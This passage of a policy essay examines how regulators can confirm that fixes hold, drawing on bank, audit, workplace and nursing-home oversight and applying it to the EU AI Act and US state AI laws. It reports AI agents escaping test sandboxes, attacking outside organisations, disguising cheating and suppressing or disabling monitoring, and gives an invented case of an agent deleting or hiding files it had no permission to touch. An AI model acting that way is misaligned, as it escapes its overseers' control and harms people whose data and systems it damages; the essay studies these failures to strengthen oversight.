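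Freddie Mac's internal auditors had been tracking a very similar problem since 2010. They closed that entry in January 2017 because they thought 14 newer issues, 13 identified by management and one by the auditors, better described the company's current risks, not because anyone had solved the problem. The change may have been sensible, but someone who looked only at the list would have seen one old problem closed and 14 recent ones, with no sign that the company had been struggling with the same weakness for about seven years. A regulator should link any replacement findings to the original and keep the original's date.

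### Letting a bank's own auditors decide

A company's internal auditors are employees or contractors who check its controls and report to its board rather than to the managers they examine. Under the OCC's August manual, bank examiners must now "substantially rely" on internal audit's checks of a repair if they rate internal audit satisfactory. Examiners check the repair themselves if internal audit hasn't, or if its rating is too low. They can ask for limited extra evidence if they have specific concerns, but they can't make a bank add a check to its audit plan just so that the OCC can rely on it.

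In *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2025) objected to the Fed's version of this policy, arguing that it would let banks themselves decide when to lift a finding. He pointed to FHFA's experience with Freddie Mac and a similar company, Fannie Mae. He also warned of plans to cut the Fed Board's supervision staff by 30% by the end of 2026, which would leave fewer people to notice a mistake.

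The April instructions partly address Barr's concern. Examiners must now assess internal audit's work on each repair before relying on it, while the October version let them rely on any internal audit function with a satisfactory rating.

FHFA's record supports Barr's concern about examiners doing little checking of their own. FHFA Office of Inspector General's *FHFA’s Adoption of Clear Guidance* (2018) examined 22 of the 78 MRAs that the agency closed between January 2015 and October 2017:

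- In nine cases, the examiners' key records cited only tests by internal audit.
- In 11, examiners had reviewed internal audit's work, but the records didn't identify any specific tests by either side.
- In two, examiners had done tests of their own, though in one of these they relied on internal audit for part of the repair.

The FHFA Office of Inspector General's *FHFA Requires the Enterprises’ Internal Audit Functions to Validate Remediation* (2018) adds that FHFA had never judged whether the two companies' internal audit functions were sound overall. The Federal Reserve and the OCC already required their examiners to make that judgement.

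In the 2012 Freddie Mac case, however, the internal auditors were right to be cautious, and the regulator closed the finding despite their warning. The Chartered IIA, the professional body for internal auditors in the UK, says that many British financial firms fined for weak controls had failed to act on warnings from people inside the firm, sometimes made years earlier. The body has an interest in promoting its members' work, but its claim fits the Freddie Mac case. A regulator that relies on internal auditors should therefore receive their full reports, including any doubts, rather than management's summary.

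### Deadlines and publicity

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit US-listed companies, uses publicity to encourage firms to fix problems. It first publishes an inspection report without its criticisms of the firm's quality controls. The PCAOB's *Remediation* explains that if the firm doesn't address these criticisms to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months, the Board makes them public. On September 1, 2026, the PCAOB (2026) released further parts of two reports for this reason.

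The firm bears the burden of proof, since a criticism becomes public unless the firm supplies evidence that it has dealt with the problem. The PCAOB's *Staff Guidelines for Developing a Satisfactory Remediation Plan*, a discussion draft, describes how the inspections director reviews that evidence and tells the firm whether to expect a favourable recommendation. The Board makes the decision.

Firms have 12 months to make the repair, so meeting the deadline doesn't show that the repair lasts. A firm that changes its procedures in the eleventh month may not have completed an audit under the new ones by then. PCAOB staff can partly make up for this. Their published guidance covers how they take later inspection results into account, and the PCAOB says they expect more from firms with repeat or persistent deficiencies.

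Overlapping inspections can also make a repair look worse than it was. StoneTurn's *Responding to PCAOB State of Flux* (2021) notes that firms carry out the audits that the next inspection will cover before the Board has ruled on their last repairs. A new report can therefore repeat a criticism that the firm has since dealt with. The same could happen with AI if a user complains in March about a failure that happened in January, before the developer installed the repair. A regulator should classify a repeat by when the failure happened, not when it was reported.

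A published criticism doesn't show that the fault still exists either. The PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* cautions that publication does not judge anything the firm did after the 12 months. The process may soon change, since the PCAOB published several discussion papers on inspections and repairs in August 2026 (Deloitte, *PCAOB Shares Discussion Materials Related to Inspection Modernization Council’s Summer 2026 Meetings*, 2026).

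When the FDA finds significant violations at a drug or device maker, it can send a warning letter, which it normally posts online. It may later send a close-out letter, but only after it has verified the corrections, usually by inspecting again. The close-out letter doesn't protect the company if inspectors find violations later.

For AI, when to publish a finding depends on what publication would reveal. A period of secrecy makes sense if a description of the hazard would help attackers use it. If knowing about the hazard would let users protect themselves, for example by not giving an agent access to important files, the regulator should publish at once.

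### When a violation counts as a repeat

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can cite an employer for a repeated violation if the same employer already has a final order against it for a substantially similar one. The two violations don't have to occur at the same site. Under a 1979 ruling in a case against the Potlatch Corporation, breaking the same specific safety standard twice normally creates a presumption that the violations are similar. The employer can rebut this presumption by showing that the conditions or hazards were different.

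Since 2010, OSHA's policy has been to look back five years for earlier violations, up from three. In 2025, the maximum penalty for a repeated violation was $165,514, ten times the maximum for an ordinary serious one.

The OCC also uses the words "substantially similar", but its August manual shortened the look-back period from five years to three. The manual isn't entirely clear about when the three years begin. Its definition of a repeat refers to the date the OCC closed the earlier MRA, but the manual also calls a concern "new" if the OCC hasn't raised it in writing in the past three years. If a bank took two years to correct a problem, a relapse would count as a repeat for three years after the close-out on the first reading, but perhaps for only one on the second. A regulator should start the period at the close-out, because otherwise a slow repair shortens it.

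Mine inspectors can act on a series of serious violations even if those violations have little in common. Under a 1977 law, the Mine Safety and Health Administration can notify a mine that it has a *pattern of violations*. If inspectors find another "significant and substantial" violation within 90 days, they order miners out of the affected area until the operator corrects the violation. They issue another order for each further serious violation until they inspect the entire mine and find none.

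The rule gave the agency strong powers, but the Labor Department's inspector general found in 2010 that the agency had not successfully used it in 32 years. One reason was that the agency counted only violations that had become final, so operators could delay enforcement by contesting citations. A 2013 rule let the agency count contested violations and removed an advance warning that had given mines time to improve before formal notice.

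| Regulator | What has to recur | Period | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA | A substantially similar violation by the same employer | Five years, by agency policy | A maximum penalty ten times higher |
| OCC | The same or a substantially similar MRA | Three years | A "repeat" label, with no set penalty in the manual |
| Mine Safety and Health Administration | Serious violations, of the same or different kinds | At least one review a year | Orders to withdraw miners |

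A pattern rule works only if the regulator keeps records of smaller violations. OCC examiners now list smaller violations in an appendix and may not track whether the bank has corrected them. They can still use several minor violations as evidence of a systemic problem, but without follow-up they may struggle to tell one long-running violation from several separate ones.

### Nursing homes that improved for the inspection

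US nursing homes that receive federal money must meet federal standards, and a home with serious deficiencies must correct them to return to good standing. Inspectors often come back to check. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that many homes passed this check and then fell below the standards again.

In *Efforts to Strengthen Federal Enforcement Have Not Deterred Some Homes from Repeatedly Harming Residents* (2007), the GAO examined 63 nursing homes in four states that each had a history of serious problems. Between fiscal years 2000 and 2005, almost half of the homes kept moving in and out of compliance, and 19 did so at least four times. They corrected their deficiencies temporarily, but later inspections found them in violation again, even after sanctions.

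A nursing home can bring in extra staff for a few weeks and pass the re-inspection honestly, since residents do get better care that day. But if care was poor because the home normally employs too few nurses, the improvement will end when the extra staff leave. Inspectors would learn more from payroll records for the months after the re-inspection, or from returning without notice.

An AI developer can make the same kind of temporary effort. While a finding is open, it might assign more people to review the model's actions, lower the threshold at which a monitor raises an alarm, or limit the number of users. Each measure can reduce harm, but the regulator has to know whether the developer will keep it. The regulator should ask what staffing and settings were in place during the test, and require notice before the developer cuts the staffing or relaxes the settings.

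### Do tougher penalties prevent repeats?

The GAO found that many of the nursing-home sanctions were weak, so the results don't necessarily mean that sanctions don't work. The median fine was between $350 and $500 a day, compared with a maximum of $3,000, and homes didn't have to pay until they had exhausted their appeals. The homes' deficiencies warranted immediate sanctions 69 times, but none followed in 15 of those cases (about 22%). The GAO also picked homes with bad records and didn't compare them with similar homes that faced tougher sanctions, so its study can't show what larger fines would have achieved.

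Workplace data offer a better comparison. *A New Estimate of the Impact of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injury Rates* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2012) found that in Pennsylvania manufacturing workplaces with 20 to 250 employees, inspections that led to a penalty reduced injuries by an average of 19% to 24% a year over the next two years. Inspections without a penalty had no such effect. This suggests penalties matter, but inspectors didn't impose them at random, and the study didn't test whether a higher penalty for a repeat prevents a third violation.

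The most direct evidence on escalation comes from air pollution. The EPA fines repeat offenders more heavily and watches them more closely. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, used data on industrial plants to model how owners decide when to invest in cleaner equipment. They estimated that without this escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher if total fines stayed the same, and that keeping damage at its existing level would require fines more than six times as high.

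These figures come from a model rather than an experiment, so they depend on its assumptions about how owners respond. The owners also knew which equipment would reduce their emissions. A heavier fine can't make an AI developer remove a cause it doesn't understand, though it might persuade the developer to hold back a product until it understands the cause.

Repeat findings may also fall because of changes at the regulator. In 2026 the PCAOB reported far fewer deficiencies in audits by the four largest firms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of such a fall arising by chance at 1 in 14,000. The article considers three explanations: better audits, a different inspection method and a more lenient regulator. The PCAOB hadn't identified any change in the firms' work that would explain the fall. To help distinguish between these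 explanations, a regulator could have inspectors re-examine a sample of older cases using the current method. If they find fewer deficiencies in the same files than the original inspectors did, the method or its application has changed.

### How broadly to define a finding

A developer can avoid repeats if the original finding is narrow enough. For example, "Version 4.1 revealed a customer's address on May 3" describes a single event that cannot happen again. But if the finding is as broad as "the model is unreliable," almost every later failure would count as a repeat, and regulators could no longer use the label to identify developers that had failed to correct a particular fault.

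The OCC's new manual limits each MRA to one concern, while its earlier rules allowed several. This makes it harder for a bank to correct two problems out of three and call the finding resolved. But splitting a broad weakness into many small findings can hide a common cause, so regulators should record the suspected cause of each finding and any related findings.

Heavy penalties for repeats can also make the evidence less reliable, because much of it comes from the companies themselves. A developer that expects a tenfold fine has a reason to search its logs less carefully or to describe a familiar failure as something new. The Federal Reserve's April instructions offer banks some protection if they find a deficiency themselves and promptly start a reasonable repair. Examiners will then normally make a non-binding observation instead of issuing an MRA.

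That should encourage reporting, but it could also leave repeated failures off the record. A bank that reported the same weakness three times, and each time started a repair that didn't last, might never receive a formal finding. A regulator can avoid this by reducing the penalty for a self-reported failure but still recording it and counting it when judging whether a later failure is a repeat. It can reserve the heaviest penalties for developers that concealed a recurrence or ignored warnings from their own staff.

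### The same fault in a successor model

AI developers replace their models so often that a finding tied to one version would soon be useless. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major model releases occur roughly every 110 days. At that rate, there would be about three releases during a 12-month repair period and about ten during a three-year look-back. The finding should apply to the developer and the hazard, much as OSHA's repeat rule applies to an employer across its sites.

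In an invented case, a company sells an agent that manages shared storage. When users ask version 1 to free up space, it deletes other teams' files without permission in 40 of 1,000 test tasks. The company trains version 1.1 to ask first, and blocks the delete command for files that belong to someone else. Version 1.1 deletes no such files in 1,000 tasks, and the regulator closes the finding.

Four months later the developer releases version 2. It doesn't delete other teams' files either, but in 30 of 1,000 tasks it moves them to a temporary folder that the system empties every night. Whether this is a repeat depends on how the regulator worded the original finding.

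| Wording of the finding | Is version 2 a repeat? | Weakness of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 deletes other teams' files | No | A new version number or a different command avoids it |
| The agent destroys data it has no permission to remove in order to complete a task | Yes | Someone has to investigate what the agent was doing |
| The agent exceeds its authority | Yes | An unapproved e-mail would count as the same fault |

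The second wording is best because it names the harm and the circumstances without specifying the technical route. As with OSHA's presumption, the regulator could treat the new failure as a repeat unless the developer shows it has a different cause.

The regulator can test this by giving the old versions the same opportunity. Suppose version 1.1, with its delete command still blocked, moves files to the temporary folder in 28 of 1,000 tasks. Then the repair closed only one route, and the failure in version 2 is a repeat. Closing the finding was also a mistake, because the regulator could have found the second route by varying the available tools in its replay test.

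If version 1.1 moves no files in 1,000 tasks, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate, a tenth of version 2's rate. The repair seems to have covered this route too, and something in the later training probably weakened it or recreated the fault. This is still a repeat of the hazard, but the developer needs a different remedy. It has to find out what changed and add the storage test to its pre-release checks. A regulator might reasonably impose a smaller penalty if the developer had already run such checks and reported the failure promptly.

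The developer could also rebut the presumption. Perhaps the storage system's documentation wrongly described the temporary folder as a permanent archive, so the information available to version 2 indicated that the files would be safe. If correcting the documentation reduces the losses from 30 in 1,000 to none, the new failure has a different cause from version 1's deletions, and the regulator should open a new finding. If version 2 still moves the files after reading that the folder is emptied every night, the documentation error does not explain the losses.

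### Who should verify an AI developer's repair

Internal auditors have some advantages over a regulator. They can examine models that the developer uses only internally, inspect training records without taking them off the premises, and return whenever the system changes. Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels at which they could work:

| Level | What the auditors check | How quickly the assurance goes out of date |
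|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, refusals and the reliability of filters | Quickly |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response | More slowly |
| Governance | Who can stop a release, and how staff report concerns | Slowest |

An audit at the model level provides the most direct evidence about a failure, but it can be out of date within one or two releases. It also needs AI safety specialists, who are scarce. Internal auditors can use more of their ordinary skills to check logs and access controls, and those checks stay valid for longer.

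Independence is harder to secure. An internal auditor at a fast-growing developer may depend on its founders for pay and promotion, and might own shares that lose value if a release is late. Gomez and colleagues suggest combining an in-house head of audit with outside specialists, which helps with expertise and credibility, but the company still chooses the specialists and decides what they see.

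Bank regulators rely on a bank's internal audit only after judging it sound, and they have examined banks for decades. An AI regulator would start without such a record. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks of AI developers yet cover governance and internal controls, so the regulator would have little information for judging a new audit department.

The regulator could reasonably let internal auditors confirm that a change is in place and keep checking that it remains. For serious hazards, the regulator or a tester it appoints should check whether the failure still occurs, using cases that neither the developer nor its auditors have seen. For less serious hazards, the regulator could accept internal audit's conclusion and retest a random sample.

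The sample can be fairly small. Suppose internal audit has wrongly approved ten repairs, and the regulator retests one in five approvals at random. If a retest always exposes a bad repair, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If a retest exposes only half of them, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A developer with only one bad approval would have a 10% to 20% chance of being caught, so serious hazards shouldn't depend on sampling. When the regulator does find a bad approval, it should reopen that case, recheck the auditors' other recent approvals and verify repairs itself until the auditors' work improves.

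## What AI law lets a regulator demand

To recheck a repair that a developer's own auditors have approved, a regulator needs a legal right to the records, the old and new models, and sometimes the weights. The European Commission has had most of these rights since August 2, 2026, when it gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. California and New York mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Under all three regimes, a developer can treat an incident as over without showing that the repair works.

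### What the Commission can ask for

The Act's strictest duties apply to *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. *Article 55*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks from a model's development. They must also report serious incidents and "possible corrective measures" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Article 55 doesn't oblige a developer to remove the cause of a risk, because a filter can also mitigate it.

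*Article 91* in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act lets the Commission request the documents a developer must keep and any other information needed to judge compliance. That could include training records, incident logs and a list of everything that affected the reward. A developer that intentionally or negligently gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine under *Article 101*. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

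The Commission should therefore ask what the developer changed, whether the cause of the failure remains, what now blocks the failure, and who can switch that control off. If it asks only what changed, the developer can truthfully describe a filter and say nothing about the cause. A developer that has to answer all four questions under threat of a fine has good reason to declare suppression.

### Access to the model

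Documents can't show how a repaired model behaves. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model when documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. The Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, and to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and the developer must not leave technical obstacles to that access.

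With such access, inspectors could replay a failure, make a model less likely to detect that it is being tested, or examine its internal activity. The regulation doesn't mention retraining a copy of the model for a reactivation test. But developers' staff routinely retrain models, so the Commission could reasonably argue that employee-level access includes retraining.

The Commission may also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluation, as far as confidentiality requires, which would help keep held-out test cases secret. If the results lead to a proposed fine, outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the developer can normally see the complete file under a duty of secrecy. They could check whether a secret test was fair without showing the cases to the developer's engineers.

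These access rules don't require a developer to preserve the version that failed or the environment in which it failed, though a replay test needs both. OpenAI voluntarily kept an encrypted internal model from the July break-in.

### Orders, commitments and reopening

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that ignores the request. It can request mitigation of a systemic risk only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, so even an alarming incident report is not enough on its own. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on a preliminary finding that the developer broke the Act.

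Restrictions, withdrawals and recalls limit a model's availability to others, so they would have done little about the July break-in, which began in OpenAI's own test environment. A mitigation request is more useful against that kind of hazard, but it is also the power that takes regulators longest to reach.

A developer can also offer to carry out mitigation measures. The Commission may make the offer binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action, even if nobody has tested the measures. By contrast, FHFA waited until Freddie Mac had completed its plan before closing the finding, but the deficiencies still appeared to remain.

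The implementing regulation lets the European Commission reopen closed proceedings if measures prove ineffective, if a developer breaks a binding commitment, or if the decision to close relied on misleading information. But someone has to discover that the measures were ineffective, and the regulation doesn't schedule a later check, so the Commission would have to write one into the commitments.

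### What "resolved" means in the Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document drafted by independent experts for the Commission. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant companies have signed it. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets deadlines for an initial incident report, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved in the incident.

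| What the model led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or stolen weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

OpenAI linked the Hugging Face break-in to its agents on July 20, so its report would have been due by July 25 if the Code covers the models involved.

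The initial report describes the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement, and what the developer has done or intends to do. The root cause analysis can come later, and must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including any mitigation that failed. The developer must also report related patterns, such as near misses, which would give a regulator part of an extent-of-condition review. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with all this information within 60 days of resolution.

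The Code defines an incident as resolved once the developer has "adopted corrective measures" to repair the harm where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The definition doesn't require evidence that the measures worked. By this wording, OpenAI could have called the takeover of its package server resolved on July 6, when it finished rebuilding the server, but agents were back on the internet two days later. Resolution also ends the updates due every four weeks, just when a regulator most needs to know whether the failure has returned.

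Other parts of the Code do require tests of mitigations, and an incident can trigger them. If the incident materially undermines the developer's reasons for accepting a model's risks, the developer must repeat its full risk assessment. The assessment must examine whether mitigations work as planned, whether anyone has bypassed them, and how likely they are to become less effective. It must also cover attacks such as harmful fine-tuning, so it could include a reactivation test. But the developer judges whether its reasons still hold, and it can declare the incident resolved before finishing the assessment.

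Independent evaluators normally take part in the full assessment. The developer chooses them and may go ahead without them if an early search finds nobody qualified. For models already on the market, the Code also provides for outside testers to study the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms are better than METR's in August, when OpenAI could redact the report.

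### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. The report must give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but it doesn't have to give a cause or a correction.

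SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer's framework can therefore matter more than its incident reports. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found no published framework from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI has since published one meant to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU Code.

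OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to determining an incident's root cause, scope and impact, and then taking steps towards longer-term solutions that address the cause. OpenAI may also hold a retrospective "if needed". The incident procedure doesn't mention testing afterwards whether the failure can be repeated. California could therefore hold OpenAI to its promise to look for the cause, but would find it harder to insist on such a test.

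New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the Act uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The Act exempts these reports from the state's public records law, so outside researchers won't be able to compare a developer's account with later failures. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The higher fine is for breaking the Act again, which is different from a repeat finding about the same hazard.

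Both laws focus on disasters. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Its critical safety incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and probably did far less than $1 billion in damage. California also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and only if catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI's agents disguised their cheating in July, so the company and the state could dispute whether that incident qualified.

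Neither law gives the state a power like Article 92 to run or examine a model. New York is still building its enforcement. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated team on November 17, while a separate state office will oversee incident reports. Another state law, Illinois' SB 315, starts in 2027.

Federal action could still weaken these laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked officials to propose federal legislation that would override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and New York was still preparing to enforce its law eleven months later.

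### Government testers without enforcement powers

The UK AI Security Institute has produced some of the most useful evidence on reported fixes, including the test of Mythos 5 that counted against Anthropic's first explanation of its incidents. But the institute has no regulation to enforce, as the chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* point out. The institute needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and it can't order a repair or keep a finding open.

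The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also relies on voluntary agreements with developers. The Commerce Department formed it from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, and its work includes testing models for national security risks. Voluntary testing can detect a failed fix, and developers may share more with a tester that can't fine them. But a developer can decline to supply the version that failed.

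### The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission began using its new powers in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said the first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

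Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission wanted to know whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

Even at this stage, the Commission could find out whether the environment from which a model escaped in September already had the controls announced in August. This is unclear from OpenAI's public reports, but dated configuration records should be enough to settle it.

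Records can't show whether a current model would still look for a way out. The Commission would need an Article 92 evaluation to find out, which it can carry out before opening formal proceedings. A formal investigation would also mainly concern past conduct, so the Commission could fine a company for assessing risk poorly in July without testing whether its December safeguards work.

### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

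Some lawyers argue that these incidents are outside the Act because they happened during tests. Article 2, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. According to the recital published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the purpose is to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*.

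The text offers several replies:

- Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development, which would mean little if the Act ignored everything before release.
- The exemption for testing doesn't cover tests "in real world conditions", and the agents did attack real organisations. The Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials, though, so an accidental escape may not count.
- Apollo Research argues that the testing exemption ends once a developer deploys a model, even if only its own staff use it.
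- The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system. An exception for purely internal uses doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

These arguments are stronger for models that staff already use in their work than for a model that has only run in training and tests. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The question is unsettled, and the courts may have to decide it.

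OpenAI's new sandboxes, network controls and offline training all apply to models before release. If the exemption covers that work, the Commission could examine a released model for a tendency to break out, but might have no right to inspect the containment that failed. SB 53 is clearer because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

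### What California's lawsuit could establish

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The suit is based on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a community (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Neither law has a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

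The suit also disputes OpenAI's claim that the July break-in was a rare coincidence. Bonta calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). If internal messages show that staff expected such an escape, they would greatly weaken OpenAI's explanation and the case for any repair based on it.

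The complaint also alleges, according to Xinhua, that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which agents escaped its control during tests, but had made only 27 public. The two counts may use different definitions, but if they don't, anyone judging OpenAI's repairs from its public incidents has had only about a third of the data. The state could check whether incidents became rarer after August if it obtained the dates of all of them and the number of agent runs.

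Bonta also alleges that in October OpenAI reported finding that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Monitoring was a large part of the August remedy. If agents can do this, a fall in alerts is poor evidence of fewer escapes.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. Other developers do have the same problem, as Anthropic's incidents show, but a court can't infer from that whether OpenAI's repairs worked.

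The state is asking the court to order an end to the alleged practices, make the defendants surrender the profits from them, and fine each of the two defendants $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total only $265,000. The orders matter more, because the court would probably have to consider whether the danger persists when deciding what OpenAI must still do about a public nuisance. It could hear expert evidence from tests of the current safeguards. It could also decide the case on whether OpenAI's past statements were misleading, without examining the repairs. The case might settle before the court rules, and the state could ask for replay tests as one of the terms.

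### Which checks the law supports

The table covers the EU because the California and New York laws mainly help with two of the checks. Regulators in those states can learn about causes through investigations and receive some field data through incident reports, but they have no general right to test models.

| Check | EU power or rule that supports it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Document requests under Article 91, and the Code's root cause analysis | The full analysis may arrive after the developer calls the incident resolved |
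| Replay test | Access to the model under Article 92, with logging switched off | No duty in the access rules to keep the failed version and its environment |
| Off-cycle test | The same access, including the right to change the system's state | No equivalent of the defeat-device rule for behaviour that is safe only in tests |
| Reactivation test | Access to the weights | No explicit right to retrain a copy, or duty to keep a version from before the fault |
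| Field data | Article 91, the Code's monitoring rules and complaints from other companies | No regular figures for both failures and exposure |
| Outside audit | Experts appointed by the Commission, and evaluators under the Code | No routine audit of repairs, and developers choose the Code's evaluators |
| Close-out | Binding commitments, and the power to reopen a case | No successful test required before closing |

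The complaints come from companies that build products on someone else's model. Since July 31, the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) has set out how they can report a suspected breach of the Act. These companies often keep their own logs, so they could supply an independent record of failures after a fix, much as Austin's school district did with its bus cameras.

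### Proposals and objections

The Commission could fill several gaps without a new law through binding commitments. A developer could promise to preserve the failed version, run an agreed number of replay tests on cases the Commission has chosen, and report failures per thousand relevant tasks for a year. The Code's definition of "resolved" could also require a successful test, with the four-weekly updates continuing until then. The Commission could change the definition during one of the regular reviews that the Code's chairs recommend, for instance every two years.

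The chairs also want a dedicated channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. Such a channel would have been useful in the Volkswagen case, where an employee's admission revealed what the tests had not. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that US states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. A state could then see whether a failure reported as resolved in New York had recurred elsewhere.

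New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has said that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A reliable kill switch would limit the damage from a failure, but it would suppress the hazard without fixing it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI come closer to demanding a repair. According to the Future of Life Institute, they require providers whose model produces unlawful content to report the incident and, where necessary, retrain or adjust the model. However, the rules cover content, not agents that escape a sandbox.

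Developers have good reason to worry that anyone with access to the weights might steal them or let someone else do so. Switching off the logs removes a record that could expose the theft. The European Commission must assess an outside expert's security before appointing them. It could reduce the risk further by testing on the developer's premises and switching off the logs that record the Commission's prompts, while leaving on those that record data leaving the building.

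The EU rules deal with trade secrets in more detail. When developers contest a proposed fine, only named outside lawyers and experts can see the unredacted file. They must tell the Commission if they join the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation. This limits leaks but can't stop an expert from remembering how a rival trains its models. For most replay and off-cycle tests, regulators don't need to know the training method and shouldn't ask for it.

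Cost is a stronger objection for small companies than for large ones. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which is about a quarter of the estimated 110 days between major model releases. The chairs drafted the Code for about 5 to 15 companies, but warn that hundreds of models may soon pass the 10^25 threshold. The Commission could reserve full testing for serious hazards and accept developers' own results for the rest, subject to spot checks. Keeping an old copy of the weights costs very little by comparison.

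Regulators may also lack the people to use their powers. The chairs want the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and recommend copying the UK institute's higher pay and faster hiring. New York's AI office announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026. An inexperienced regulator could approve a bad repair or reject a good one, so it should first try its tests on models with known faults. Until it has enough specialists, it can appoint outside experts, but they may also work for developers. The implementing regulation therefore requires the Commission to consider an expert's contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months.
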